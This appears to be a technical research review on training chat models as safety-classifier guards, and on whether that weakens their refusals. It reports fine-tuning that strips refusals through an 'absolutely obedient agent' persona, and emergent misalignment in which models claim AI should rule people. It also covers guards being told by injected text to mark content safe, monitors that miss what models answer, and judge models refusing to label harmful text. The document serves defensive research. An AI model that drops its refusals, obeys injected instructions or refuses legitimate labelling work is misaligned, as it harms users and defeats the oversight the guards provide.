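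Older work on classification suggests that a guard may output labels even outside its template. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, trained mT5, a language model with 13 billion weights, to answer only "True" or "False" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. After 300 steps, 90% of its answers to trivia questions were also "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it gave one of those labels in more than 99% of its attempts to translate English into German.

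Wang and colleagues also found that a model learns the answer format before the task. They compared the updates from correctly labeled examples with updates from the same examples with shuffled labels, which can teach only the format. The two sets of updates pointed in almost the same direction at the start of training, but their similarity fell to about 0.2 by step 400. Even a short period of guard training could therefore teach a model to answer with labels outside the classification task. But the model they studied, mT5, wasn't a chat model, so it had no refusal behavior to weaken and no chat markers to help it distinguish between settings.

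How well a guard separates classification from chat may depend on which markers the two share. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a chat model's assessment of harm is easiest to read at the markers that open the assistant's turn, and much harder in the words of the reply. Granite Guardian kept its chat model's template, so it learned to write "Yes" or "No" right after those markers. If sharing markers makes classifier training affect chat behavior, Granite Guardian should lose more refusals than a guard with completely different markers. However, it apparently still refused 17 of 20 harmful requests in Hossain and colleagues' test.

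### Overlap with safety training

Guard training might do more damage than labeling movie reviews because it uses the same kind of prompts as safety training. The nearest evidence comes from Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They taught Llama 2 base models to chat and gave them safety training on harmful prompts paired with Llama 2 Chat's replies. Some models received the safety examples most similar to the task they would learn next, some the least similar, and some a random selection. Each model then learned either Alpaca or SAMSum, a set of chat summaries. These are the shares of unsafe replies afterward:

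| Model and number of safety examples | New task | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 5,000 | Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, 5,000 | SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 7B, 1,000 | Alpaca | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| 7B, 1,000 | SAMSum | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |
| 13B, 5,000 | Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, 5,000 | SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| 13B, 1,000 | Alpaca | 56.0% | 59.3% | 50.3% |
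| 13B, 1,000 | SAMSum | 85.7% | 80.0% | 77.0% |

Models whose safety examples resembled the new task did worse than those with the least similar examples in all eight comparisons, by about six percentage points on average. But models with randomly selected examples did worst in three of the comparisons, which is hard to explain by similarity alone. The largest gap, 10.3 points, also overstates the effect of fine-tuning, because the models already differed before learning the new task. Averaged over the tasks in the study, the 13B models with 5,000 similar safety examples gave unsafe replies 16.7% of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 10.3% for those with the least similar examples.

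Applying this result to guards requires a long inference. Hsiung and colleagues varied the safety data and kept the later training the same, while the question about guards is what happens when the later training contains harmful prompts. They also measured similarity using a model's activation at the last token of each answer. A guard example and a refusal can share a prompt, but the guard example ends in "unsafe" and the refusal ends in a polite sentence, so this method might not rate them as similar.

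Overlap could also help, if practice in recognizing harm makes a model more likely to refuse. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by training two copies of a chat model to write the same two labels in the same template, one copy on harmful and harmless requests and the other on movie reviews. If overlap weakens refusal on balance, the copy trained on requests should refuse less in chat than the copy trained on reviews.

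### A change of persona

Fine-tuning can also change what kind of character a model plays. In 2025, researchers trained chat models to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. In unrelated conversations, the models' answers then sometimes included malicious advice or claims that AI should rule over people. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. A common explanation is that the model learned to act like someone who would write such code.

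Labeling harm should be different from producing it, because a correct label is honest and useful. Someone who reads a threat and writes "unsafe" is a careful moderator, who would be unlikely to help carry out the threat. The emergent misalignment experiments offer some support for this. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the model wrote the same kind of code but didn't become malicious elsewhere. The effect of training seems to depend on what the output implies about its writer's intentions.

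On this account, ordinary guard training should leave refusals alone or make the model slightly more cautious. It could weaken refusals if the labels seemed to reflect indifference to harm. For example, a company's policy might cover only spam, so a detailed threat would be labeled "safe". A model trained on many such examples might learn to apply policies literally, or it might learn that threats are acceptable. A guard that writes harmful text before tagging it, as Self-Guard's models do in their second stage of training, would be at greater risk.

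Deliberately changing a model's persona can remove refusals. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 examples in which it described itself as an absolutely obedient agent and agreed to whatever the user asked. Harmful answers rose from 0% to 79.5%, though the training aimed at obedience rather than any particular harmful task. When training strongly penalized changes to the first five tokens of the answer, the rate reached only 8.1%. Much of what looks like a new persona may therefore be a habit of opening with agreement. Training a model as a safety classifier doesn't teach that habit unless the label is "Yes".

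### What each explanation predicts

More than one of these explanations could be right. An early loss of refusal openings would be a kind of forgetting, and a separate template could limit both. In the guard's own template, they all predict that the model will write labels, so a test of label accuracy can't tell them apart. Their predictions differ in chat:

| Explanation | In the guard template | In the chat template | Tested so far |
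|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Accurate labels | Fewer refusals and more harmful answers as the weights move further | On mathematics, medical questions and general instructions. The gpt-oss-safeguard models' small loss of safety fits, but nobody has measured the change in their weights or refusal directions |
| First tokens | A label where a refusal would begin | An early loss of refusals, to labels or to harmful answers, and a smaller loss in guards that reason first | On harmful answers, database queries and summaries, but not on guards |
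| Template | Labels | Most refusals survive, with greater loss if the two templates share markers | On mathematics and general instructions, but not on guards |
| Overlap | Accurate labels, even for requests the model used to refuse | More loss than from labeling movie reviews | Only by varying the safety data, with Alpaca and summaries as the new tasks |
| Persona | The judgments of a careful moderator | Little change or more caution, unless the labels excuse serious harm | On insecure code and obedience training, but not on labels |

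## Whether a guard model needs to refuse at all

Forgetting, template effects and the other explanations concern how a guard replies in ordinary chat, but most guards aren't used for chat. Software sends them text, reads the verdict and acts on it. A guard can do this without refusing, and refusing can interfere with it. Refusal matters when someone uses the guard for something else, such as talking to users or writing the reply that replaces a blocked one.

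### The case that lost refusals are harmless

In the simplest setup OpenAI suggests for gpt-oss-safeguard, the model returns a single character, 0 or 1. A program reads it and might then filter the message, rank a post lower or send it to a moderator. Any refusal the user sees comes from that program.

Some guards have no way to refuse. GLiGuard, a small moderation model, reads a text together with a list of possible labels and scores all the labels at once without writing any words, as Pioneer's *GLiGuard* explains. Its labels cover whether a text is safe, which of 14 kinds of harm it contains, which jailbreak strategy a prompt uses and whether another model's reply was a refusal, according to *GLiGuard* (2026). Meta's Prompt Guard filters are built on DeBERTa, a model for reading text rather than holding conversations, as *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025)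 notes. The question of whether a model still refuses harmful requests doesn't apply to either of these. A guard that writes "unsafe" does much the same job, so its own refusals don't seem to matter for that job either.

Some simple arithmetic makes the same point. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 harmful requests and its guard misses 10% of them. The main model gets those 1,000 requests and answers 5%, or 50. The share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer is

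$$m \times a = 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.005$$

where $m$ is the share of harmful requests the guard misses and $a$ is the share of those missed requests that the main model answers. The result is 0.5%. Halving the guard's miss rate would halve it to 0.25%. The guard's own refusal rate isn't in the formula, so the result would be 0.5% whether guard training had preserved every refusal or destroyed them all.

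The calculation is easy to get wrong because $a$ has to be measured on the requests the guard misses, and the main model may be more likely than average to answer those. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven safety monitors, four of them guard models. All seven caught a larger share of the requests a chatbot refused than of those it answered. Suppose the main model would answer 5% of all harmful requests, and the guard misses 10% of harmful requests overall but 30% of the ones the main model would answer. Then 1.5% get through, three times the simple estimate of 0.5%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) combined several defenses against jailbreaks and found that testing each layer separately underestimated how much would get through in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

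Overlapping mistakes are a serious problem for anyone relying on two layers. They make the guard's accuracy more important on the requests the main model would answer, but they don't make its refusals useful. A fall in refusals could still be a warning sign if it happened because the guard had become worse at recognizing harm. Developers can check for this by testing whether the guard's labels are accurate, and should do so after retraining, which sometimes makes a guard less accurate.

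### When a judge refuses to judge

A guard model that refuses to label harmful text is a worse classifier. If it is given a threat to label and answers "I can't help with that", the program calling it gets no verdict and must either block the text or let it through. Letting it through exposes people to the content that triggered the refusal, while blocking everything the guard doesn't label could remove a news report about violence or a victim's account of abuse.

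General-purpose models can refuse to label harmful text. Karne used Claude Opus 5 to decide whether a chatbot's replies gave harmful help. Karne explained in the instructions that the text already existed, so refusing to label it wouldn't prevent any harm, but the model still declined to label some replies. An older Claude model judged those, and Karne labeled what remained by hand. When repeating the experiment with another chatbot, Karne counted unlabeled replies as refusals by the chatbot, which could make it look safer than it was.

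Filters around a model can cause the same problem. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label videos shown to accounts posing as teenagers and adults. Safety filters blocked about 1.1% of the requests, so the audit undercounted the most explicit harms. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) asked models to predict how images would make people feel. GPT-4.1 withheld ratings for sexually explicit images, and Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld them for both sexually explicit images and severe gore. These cases aren't good evidence about trained refusal, because a provider's filter can block a request that the model would have labeled.

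Refusals to label seem much rarer when the content is text and the prompt asks for one of two verdicts. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu had six chat models decide whether to flag items from seven safety benchmarks, and only 2 of 8,388 outputs couldn't be read as verdicts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant hate speech, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 gave valid labels to all 25,974 TikTok comments. Most chat models apparently already treat a request for a verdict differently from a request for help, so guard training has little refusal to remove when the prompt uses the guard's own template.

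A model can return a valid label that is wrong. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items in Hu's test, perhaps because it was overcautious and the output format didn't allow it to refuse. But option A always meant "flag", so the model may just have preferred A. The four dedicated guards Hu tested raised fewer false alarms than the chat models, but several of them missed more harmful content when it fell outside their documented categories.

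### What developers intend guards to do

Developers mostly describe their guards as tools for labeling. OpenAI presents gpt-oss-safeguard as one of several layers of protection and lets developers decide "how, if at all," to use the model's conclusions. In its guide, OpenAI suggests using the models to label posts, help moderators sort cases and test a new policy before it takes effect. It advises against running them on every event, because they are slower and more expensive than ordinary classifiers. OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that may be risky, then runs its internal reasoning guard on that content.

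The 2026 model card *SingGuard NSFA 4B GGUF* describes a guard against threats such as prompt injection and misuse of an AI agent's tools. It can write out its reasoning for later audits or use small classification layers to return a verdict in about 50 milliseconds. The guard doesn't answer the user's request in either mode.

People can use a guard in other ways, though, and the property they need from it depends on the use:

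| Use | What the guard needs | Must it refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving labels to software | Label accuracy | No |
| Explaining labels to moderators | Label accuracy, with reasons that support the label | No |
| Advising the main model | Label accuracy and sound advice | No, but the main model must |
| Writing replacement answers | Label accuracy and the ability to refuse helpfully | Often |
| Answering users and judging harm | Refusal and label accuracy | Yes |
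| Chatting with users, after someone reuses open weights | Refusal | Yes |
| Judging text that contains instructions | Instruction following and label accuracy | No |

### Open weights reused for chat

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) recommends against making the guards "the core functionality with which end users interact", though OpenAI tested them in chat in case someone used the open weights that way. In the model card, OpenAI also describes the guards as intended for safety work and recommends the original gpt-oss models for everything else. But the Apache 2.0 license lets people modify and deploy the guards freely.

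Someone could easily start chatting with a guard model by accident. Sample code on the larger model's Hugging Face page sends it the question "What is the capital of France?" with no policy attached. OpenAI's guide says the simplest way to interact with the smaller model is to run a command that opens a chat session. A developer who tries either one may get a sensible answer and conclude from the name "safeguard" that the model would make an especially safe chatbot.

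A guard in this position needs to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely, and accurate labels won't protect its users. But weaker refusals give little extra help to a determined attacker, who could download the original chat model and train its refusals away. OpenAI reasoned similarly about the gravest risks. It added no biological or cybersecurity data when it trained the guards, so it concluded that its earlier worst-case estimates for gpt-oss still applied.

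Ordinary users have more to lose if a guard model is used as a chatbot. Someone who mentions wanting to harm themselves isn't trying to defeat the model's safety training, but the gpt-oss-safeguard models gave unsafe replies in such conversations more often than the chat models they came from.

### Guards that write explanations

OpenAI's guide also describes a longer output format, with a verdict, the rules that apply, a confidence level and a short rationale. The rationale helps a moderator check the decision. OpenAI says the model's raw reasoning is for developers and safety practitioners, and shouldn't be shown to general users.

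A moderator needs an explanation that supports the label. Huang and colleagues considered rewarding their guard for using the right keywords, but found that the guard could score well by labeling a request harmful while arguing that it was harmless. They used another language model to check that the label and explanation agreed. Refusal wouldn't have fixed this mismatch, and a guard that declined to discuss a threat couldn't explain what was wrong with it.

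GuardAdvisor, a guard model from Huang and colleagues, writes its explanations for the main model rather than for a moderator. When it finds a problem, the software adds its explanation to the user's request and lets the main model respond. This is meant to avoid blocking requests that the main model could have handled safely. The researchers report that GuardAdvisor uses less than 5% of the computing power the main model uses.

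The guard still doesn't need to refuse under this arrangement, but the main model's refusals matter more. In the earlier example, the guard blocked 90% of harmful requests. An advisor instead sends that 90% back to the main model with a warning. If the main model answers 1% of them, another 0.9% of all harmful requests get through, which raises the total from 0.5% to 1.4%. The added risk could be worthwhile if the warnings work well and blocking would have frustrated many legitimate users.

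### Guards that write replacement answers

A guard that writes the replies to blocked requests acts as a chatbot for the hardest part of the conversation. In *SLM as Guardian*, Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2024) trained one small model both to detect harmful queries and to write safe replies. They had search engines in mind, and their categories of harmful query range from hacking and self-harm to stock predictions and insults aimed at the assistant. A fixed refusal is a poor reply to some of these. Someone asking about suicide needs a careful response, while someone asking about a future share price may only need to be told that nobody can predict it reliably.

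This use requires both accurate labels and refusals. The model won't write the safe reply if it wrongly labels a query as safe, and a correct label doesn't help if the model then answers the query anyway. Kwon and colleagues report weighted F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.91 for detection on two tests, compared with 0.54 and 0.70 for Llama Guard. Some of that advantage probably comes from categories Llama Guard wasn't designed to flag. They also report that their model's replies were at least as good as those of publicly available models. Their model learned to write safe replies directly, so we can't tell from this result whether refusals would survive training on labels alone.

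A developer can also use separate models to detect harmful answers and to replace them. *MLLM-Protector* (2024) uses a detector that outputs a single number. When the detector flags an answer as harmful, a second model reads the question and the answer and writes a harmless version. The detector doesn't need to refuse anything, because the second model writes the replacement the user sees.

Even the second model can refuse too much. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that are supposed to rewrite hateful text without the hate, which they can't do if they refuse the text. The paper points out that toxic content is expected in this task and doesn't by itself justify a refusal.

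### One model that answers and judges

A company may want one model to both do its normal work and catch harmful requests. *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production* (2026) describes a small model that turns plain-language instructions into code for automated workflows. Its developers added harmful queries to the training data and trained the model to answer them with a special flag. The flag isn't valid code, so it can't run as a workflow, but the surrounding software can detect it and show the user an appropriate message. In testing, the model flagged all the harmful queries in five categories, including self-harm and jailbreaks, and wrote code about as well as before.

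This model's flag is both a label and a refusal, so it can't lose one and keep the other. There is also no second model to refuse the requests it misses. If it misses 10% of harmful requests and carries them out, 20 times as many get through as in the two-model example.

A developer could add a second check by asking the same model to judge its own answers, but the two checks would probably share many mistakes. Karne found that the chatbot's internal harm signal was weaker for requests it answered than for those it refused, so the model may be least able to recognize harm in the requests it fails to refuse. Anyone fine-tuning a model for both roles should measure its refusals in chat as well as the accuracy of its labels.

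### Content that contains instructions

A hostile post might include a line telling the guard to mark it as safe. The guard should treat that line as part of the post and still apply its policy. To do this, it must follow instructions only from the right source. Refusing wouldn't help, because the moderator still needs a label.

Good scores on ordinary text don't guarantee that a guard model will hold to its instructions. The gpt-oss-safeguard models label text more accurately than the chat models they came from, but they did worse on most of OpenAI's tests of whether a model follows its standing instructions. OpenAI's guide recommends stating the required output near the start of the policy and again near the end, and specifying which rule takes precedence when two conflict. These steps should make the verdicts more consistent, but OpenAI doesn't present them as a defense against hostile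 text.

A guard like GLiGuard, which only scores labels, can't follow an instruction to write something else, but misleading text could still change its scores. Developers can test both guards that score labels and guards that generate text by having them label the same content with and without an irrelevant instruction, then counting how often the verdict changes. They should include harmless content, since a guard that flags every text containing an instruction would pass a test made only of harmful examples.

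## Ways to train a classifier and keep refusal

A developer who wants accurate labels without weakening refusals can leave the chat model's weights alone, add examples of refusal to the training data, or limit how far training changes the model. Leaving the weights alone is the safest choice because the original model's refusals can't change. The evidence for the other two methods comes from tasks other than training safety classifiers.

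### Leaving the chat model's weights alone

The simplest approach is to keep two copies of the chat model, fine-tune one to write labels, and use the other for chat. Training the first copy can't change the second. The drawback is the extra compute, because each message has to go through two large models.

The guard can also be a much smaller model that never chats. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes LeanGuard, an encoder model that scores text without writing any. It matched a much larger guard that reasons before each verdict. LeanGuard reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so a long conversation won't fit.

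Another design adds a small classifier that reads the activations the chat model already produces. *ShieldHead* attaches the classifier to the model's last layer, beside the part that chooses the next word. The classifier doesn't change how the chat model runs.

*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared several such classifiers with ordinary guards. The table gives their AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random unsafe text as more dangerous than a random safe one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

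| Classifier | Qwen2.5 7B, prompts | Qwen2.5 7B, replies | Gemma 2 9B, prompts | Gemma 2 9B, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model asked for a verdict, no training | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Small separate guard | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Side network on activations | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Full-size guard, trained with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

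The side network is a scaled-down version of the chat model that reads the larger model's activations at every layer. It adds less than 1% to the computation, while a full-size guard doubles it. It beat the full-size guard with Qwen and trailed it by 0.01 with Gemma, so it loses little or no label accuracy. The chat model's performance doesn't change. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports similar savings for a classifier that checks a reply as the model writes it. That classifier has 15.6 million weights of its own and was competitive with separate guards of 4 to 12 billion.

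These classifiers may miss the same harmful requests that the chat model fails to refuse, because they rely on the kind of internal harm signal that Karne found to be weaker for requests the model answered.

A side network can also supply refusals. Krishna and colleagues trained one to make replies safer. When the classifier flagged a prompt, their system blended the side network's scores for each possible next word with the chat model's scores. Safety on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts, improved by 93%, and the model kept 98% of its performance on a general conversation test. This could help a developer whose chat model refuses too little.

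### Why an adapter that is off can't affect refusal

A LoRA adapter needs much less memory than a second model. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) trains adapters to detect harmful content and gives the model a separate path for chat, so moderation can't make its replies worse. It reports 100 to 1,000 times fewer added weights than existing approaches, with no loss of moderation accuracy.

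With the adapter on, each layer that has one computes

$$h = Wx + s\,BAx$$

where $x$ is the layer's input and $s\,BA$ is the scaled adapter. Switching the adapter off leaves $Wx$. Training never changed the original weights $W$, so the first layer produces the same output as it did in the original chat model. The next layer then receives the same input as before, and so on to the last. The model gives every possible next word the same probability as it did before guard training, and so it refuses just as often. This is true whatever the adapter learned and however long the developer trained it.

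The guarantee no longer holds if the developer merges the adapter into the weights, saving $W + sBA$ as a single matrix, and doesn't keep the original. Chat software could also leave the adapter on by mistake. An adapter is slower than a side network because, after labeling a prompt, the model has to process it again with the adapter off before replying. It can't reuse the activations from the first pass, since they include the adapter's changes.

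### Adding refusals in the right format

Developers can include refusals in the training data if they need one set of weights to do both jobs, or if they want to release a guard that is reasonably safe when someone chats with it.

Eiras and colleagues found that the format of the refusal examples matters a great deal. In their method, Paraphrase, a second language model rewrites existing examples to match the format and style of the new task. For a multiple-choice task, it would lay out a harmful request and its refusal like a multiple-choice question and its answer.

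The tests used Llama 2 7B Chat and PIQA examples, including versions altered to weaken safety. In most cases, adding 1% rewritten refusals to the training data kept attack success below 5%. In the hardest case, which combined commands with the "absolutely obedient agent" template, refusals in their usual format never brought attack success below 40%, even when they made up half the training data.

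Adding rewritten refusals usually reduced task accuracy only slightly, if at all. When GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on PIQA in its normal format, adding 10% rewritten refusals raised accuracy from 86.9% to 89.1%, but when the examples were commands, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 68.9%. Paraphrase also led to more refusals of harmless questions than the other ways of adding safety data, though still fewer than with the original model, which refused 78% of them.

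Copying Paraphrase exactly would teach a guard to refuse to label the text it most needs to label, because the training data would pair harmful messages in the guard's template with refusals. But a guard developer can still use the principle behind Paraphrase, which is to put refusals in the setting where the model needs to refuse. For a guard, that means training on labels in the guard's template and on refusals in the ordinary chat template. Qi and colleagues' experiment with nonsense words suggests that this can work.

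### Choosing which refusals to add

Zhang and colleagues found that adding safety examples at random gives inconsistent results and can make a model much less safe. Their method, DataRx, searches for examples that correct the model's current mistakes.

It starts with 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 paired with harmful answers. The researchers run both sets through the model and average the activations at the end of each text, which gives a refusal center $C_r$ and a compliance center $C_c$ at every layer. Any request and reply, together called $d$, then gets a refusal score:

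$$R(d) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^\ell(d),\,C_r^\ell\big) - \cos\big(h^\ell(d),\,C_c^\ell\big)\Big]$$

Here $h^\ell(d)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $L$ is the number of layers, and cos is cosine similarity. A positive score means the text looks more like a refusal than like compliance.

For each candidate example, the model writes its own reply to the request. The selection score is the refusal score of the example's reply minus that of the model's reply, and DataRx keeps the examples with the highest selection scores. When a user asks how to deface Mount Rushmore, the example's refusal scores 0.14 and the model's more talkative reply scores −0.10, so the selection score is 0.24. When a user asks how to rob the Louvre, the model already refuses. The example's reply scores 0.148 and the model's scores 0.172, so the selection score is −0.024 and DataRx ranks the example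 low.

A simpler experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the idea. They sorted harmful prompts by whether the model already refused them, then paired all of them with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the prompts the model had answered unsafely gave lower attack success in all three models.

The next table shows the main results, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. The rates are averages over seven tasks and three sets of harmful prompts.

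| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 19.06% | 78.75% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.23% | 50.08% | 88.31% |
| BeaverTails, Paraphrase | 20.46% | 17.69% | 72.59% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.70% | 12.29% | 62.43% |
| Aegis, random | 7.50% | 13.77% | 37.77% |
| Aegis, Paraphrase | 6.07% | 9.59% | 30.14% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.31% | 4.64% | 29.96% |

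DataRx is less powerful than the drop from 59.23% to 13.70% suggests. Llama's rate was 20.24% with no safety examples, so most of the drop comes from avoiding the harm that random BeaverTails examples did. For Llama and Mistral, a random selection from Aegis, a different safety dataset, worked better than the best selection from BeaverTails. DataRx also considers only harmful requests paired with refusals, while random selection can pick examples whose "safe" reply isn't a refusal, so some of DataRx's advantage must come from that filter. A competing method that filters for refusals and then samples evenly across types of harm reached 6.04% for Llama with Aegis, close to DataRx's 4.31%.

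Random BeaverTails examples raised Llama's rate most after training on WinoGrande and MedQA, by more than 60 points each. In both tasks the model chooses an option, so the safety examples may have been the only full replies in the training sets, and a few bad ones could have had a large influence. A guard trained mostly on one-word labels would also see few full replies other than the refusals, so its developer should read the refusals before adding them.

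Task accuracy generally stayed within about two percentage points of ordinary training, though Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 54.4% to 51.2% with DataRx and BeaverTails. Better safety usually came with more refusals of harmless requests. All the attack success rates come from Llama Guard 3, which is unreliable on very short replies.

### Lower learning rates

Lowering the learning rate is the easiest way to limit how much training changes a model. It usually made Zhang and colleagues' models somewhat less accurate, though guards may respond differently. *AEGIS* (2024) describes a guard trained with LoRA at a rate of 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the lower rate that Zhang and colleagues tried. That guard started from Llama Guard, and the training description includes no test of refusals, so the example shows only that some developers already use low learning rates. A low rate also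 protects less in a long training run, because many small updates can add up to a large change.

### Rehearsing and protecting old behavior

The six protective methods that Alssum and colleagues tried come from continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting earlier ones. Sentiment labeling is the closest of their tasks to training a safety classifier.

| Method | How it protects refusals | Attack success, sentiment | Accuracy, sentiment | Attack success, math | Accuracy, math |
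|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 6.2% | 95.4% | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| DER | Replays safety prompts and matches the original model's outputs | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| A-GEM | Cancels the part of an update that would increase loss on safety examples | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.9% | 22.6% |
| Refresh | Replays safety examples, with a brief unlearning step before each update | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.2% | 22.0% |
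| LwF | Keeps last-layer activations on the new task close to the original's | 2.1% | 94.5% | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| EWC | Penalizes changes to weights that matter for safety | 1.6% | 92.2% | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| MagMax | Merges the changes from safety training and task training afterward | 2.2% | 90.4% | 16.0% | 22.8% |

DER and A-GEM had the best balance, losing at most one point of accuracy on sentiment and two or three on mathematics. DER stores a set of safety prompts $\mathcal{B}$ together with the original model's logits $z$, which are its scores for each possible next token. It then trains on

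$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{B}}\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's logits and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. Matching all the scores preserves more of the original behavior than copying the refusal alone, because they also include how likely the model was to say something else.

A-GEM edits weight updates that conflict with the safety examples. Suppose the new task would move two weights by (3, −1), while training on the safety examples would move them by (0, 1). These updates move the second weight in opposite directions, so A-GEM removes that part of the new task's update and applies (3, 0).

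DER looks like the best fit for guards. A developer could store harmful requests in the ordinary chat template and train on labels in the guard's template, so the two parts of the loss would never have different target outputs for the same input. LwF would fit less well because it keeps activations close to the original model's on the new task's examples, which are where a guard needs to change.

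DER doesn't need much safety data. In a harder test, where a tenth of the mathematics training examples were harmful, attack success was 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with 50. But DER made the model overcautious. When a tenth of the sentiment data was harmful, the model refused 8.9% of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 1.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.4% with LwF.

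### Steering training away from the refusal directions

*RefusalGuard* describes a way to protect refusal inside the model. It freezes the weights and learns small edits to the activations, with a penalty on any edit that moves them along the original refusal directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert P(\tilde h - h)\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is an activation before the edit and $\tilde h$ is the same activation afterward. $P$ keeps only the part of their difference that lies along the refusal directions, so the model can change freely in every other direction.

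The researchers compared it with ordinary LoRA training on harmless data, using Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training task | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 34–39% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical exam questions | 33–38% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

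Accuracy fell by about two points in each case. Gemma 2 2B lost 3.7 points on mathematics. The comparison between LoRA and RefusalGuard changes two things at once, because RefusalGuard adds a penalty and also edits activations, while LoRA changes how the layers compute. A separate test varied only the penalty. With no penalty, activation editing led to an attack success rate of 41%. A penalty of 0.1 reduced that to 12% and lowered accuracy by about one point. At 0.5, the rate was 7%, the same as before fine-tuning, but accuracy was about three points lower.

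Protecting refusal might reduce performance more in a guard model. Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions are similar in a model's middle layers, so protecting the refusal direction could make it harder to sharpen the harm direction for labeling. But the developer can switch the edits off for chat, as with a LoRA adapter, and the original refusals then return whether or not there was a penalty.

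Some defenses address a different problem, harmful answers in the training data. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses a guard model to score each part of a training answer, then pulls the model being fine-tuned toward its original behavior wherever the text looks unsafe. A correct label isn't harmful, so the method would probably treat a classifier's training data as safe and work almost exactly like ordinary fine-tuning.

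### Which methods researchers have tested on guards

Researchers have tested small separate guard models, classifiers on activations, and LoRA adapters for labeling harmful text. These designs don't change the chat model's weights, so the researchers didn't need to show by experiment that it still refused harmful requests.

Nobody seems to have tested Paraphrase, DataRx, the continual-learning methods or RefusalGuard for training a guard model. The closest result is the sentiment experiment with DER and the other continual-learning methods. FW-SSR, Hossain and colleagues' penalty, is the only one of these training constraints with results from guard models, but they used it on finished guards that were being trained to follow instructions. A developer who chooses any of these methods should therefore test the guard's refusals before relying on them.

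### A before-and-after test

The tester needs the original chat model, the guard made from it, and both templates. That gives four sets of results:

| | Guard template | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| **Original chat model** | How well it labels without guard training | How often it refuses at the start |
| **Guard** | How much its labels improved | What happened to its refusals |

Both models should get the same prompts with the same settings, preferably in the same week and with the same version of the grader. The prompts should include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and ordinary questions. In the guard template, the tester measures how much harmful text the model catches and how often it flags harmless text. In the chat template, the tester uses the harmless requests that sound harmful to measure over-refusal, and the ordinary questions to check whether the guard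 can still hold a conversation.

Replies to harmful requests in chat are sorted into four groups: refusal, label reply, incoherent text and harmful compliance. Careful answers that leave out the dangerous part fit none of these, so they need a separate count.

The tester should use at least two automatic graders from different developers. A person should then read every reply on which the graders disagree and a sample of the very short replies. If the guard uses an adapter, the tester can first run a quicker check by turning the adapter off and comparing the model's next-word probabilities with the original's on a handful of prompts. They should match apart from tiny rounding differences. A larger gap means the adapter is still on or has been merged into the weights.

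The number of prompts depends on how small a change the tester wants to detect. Three percentage points is a reasonable target, since the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model lost about that much on average in OpenAI's harder safety test. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests and the guard to 8%. Because both models answer the same prompts, the number needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{\delta^2}$$

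where $\delta$ is the change, 0.03, and $d$ is the share of prompts on which one model gives a harmful answer and the other doesn't. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size.

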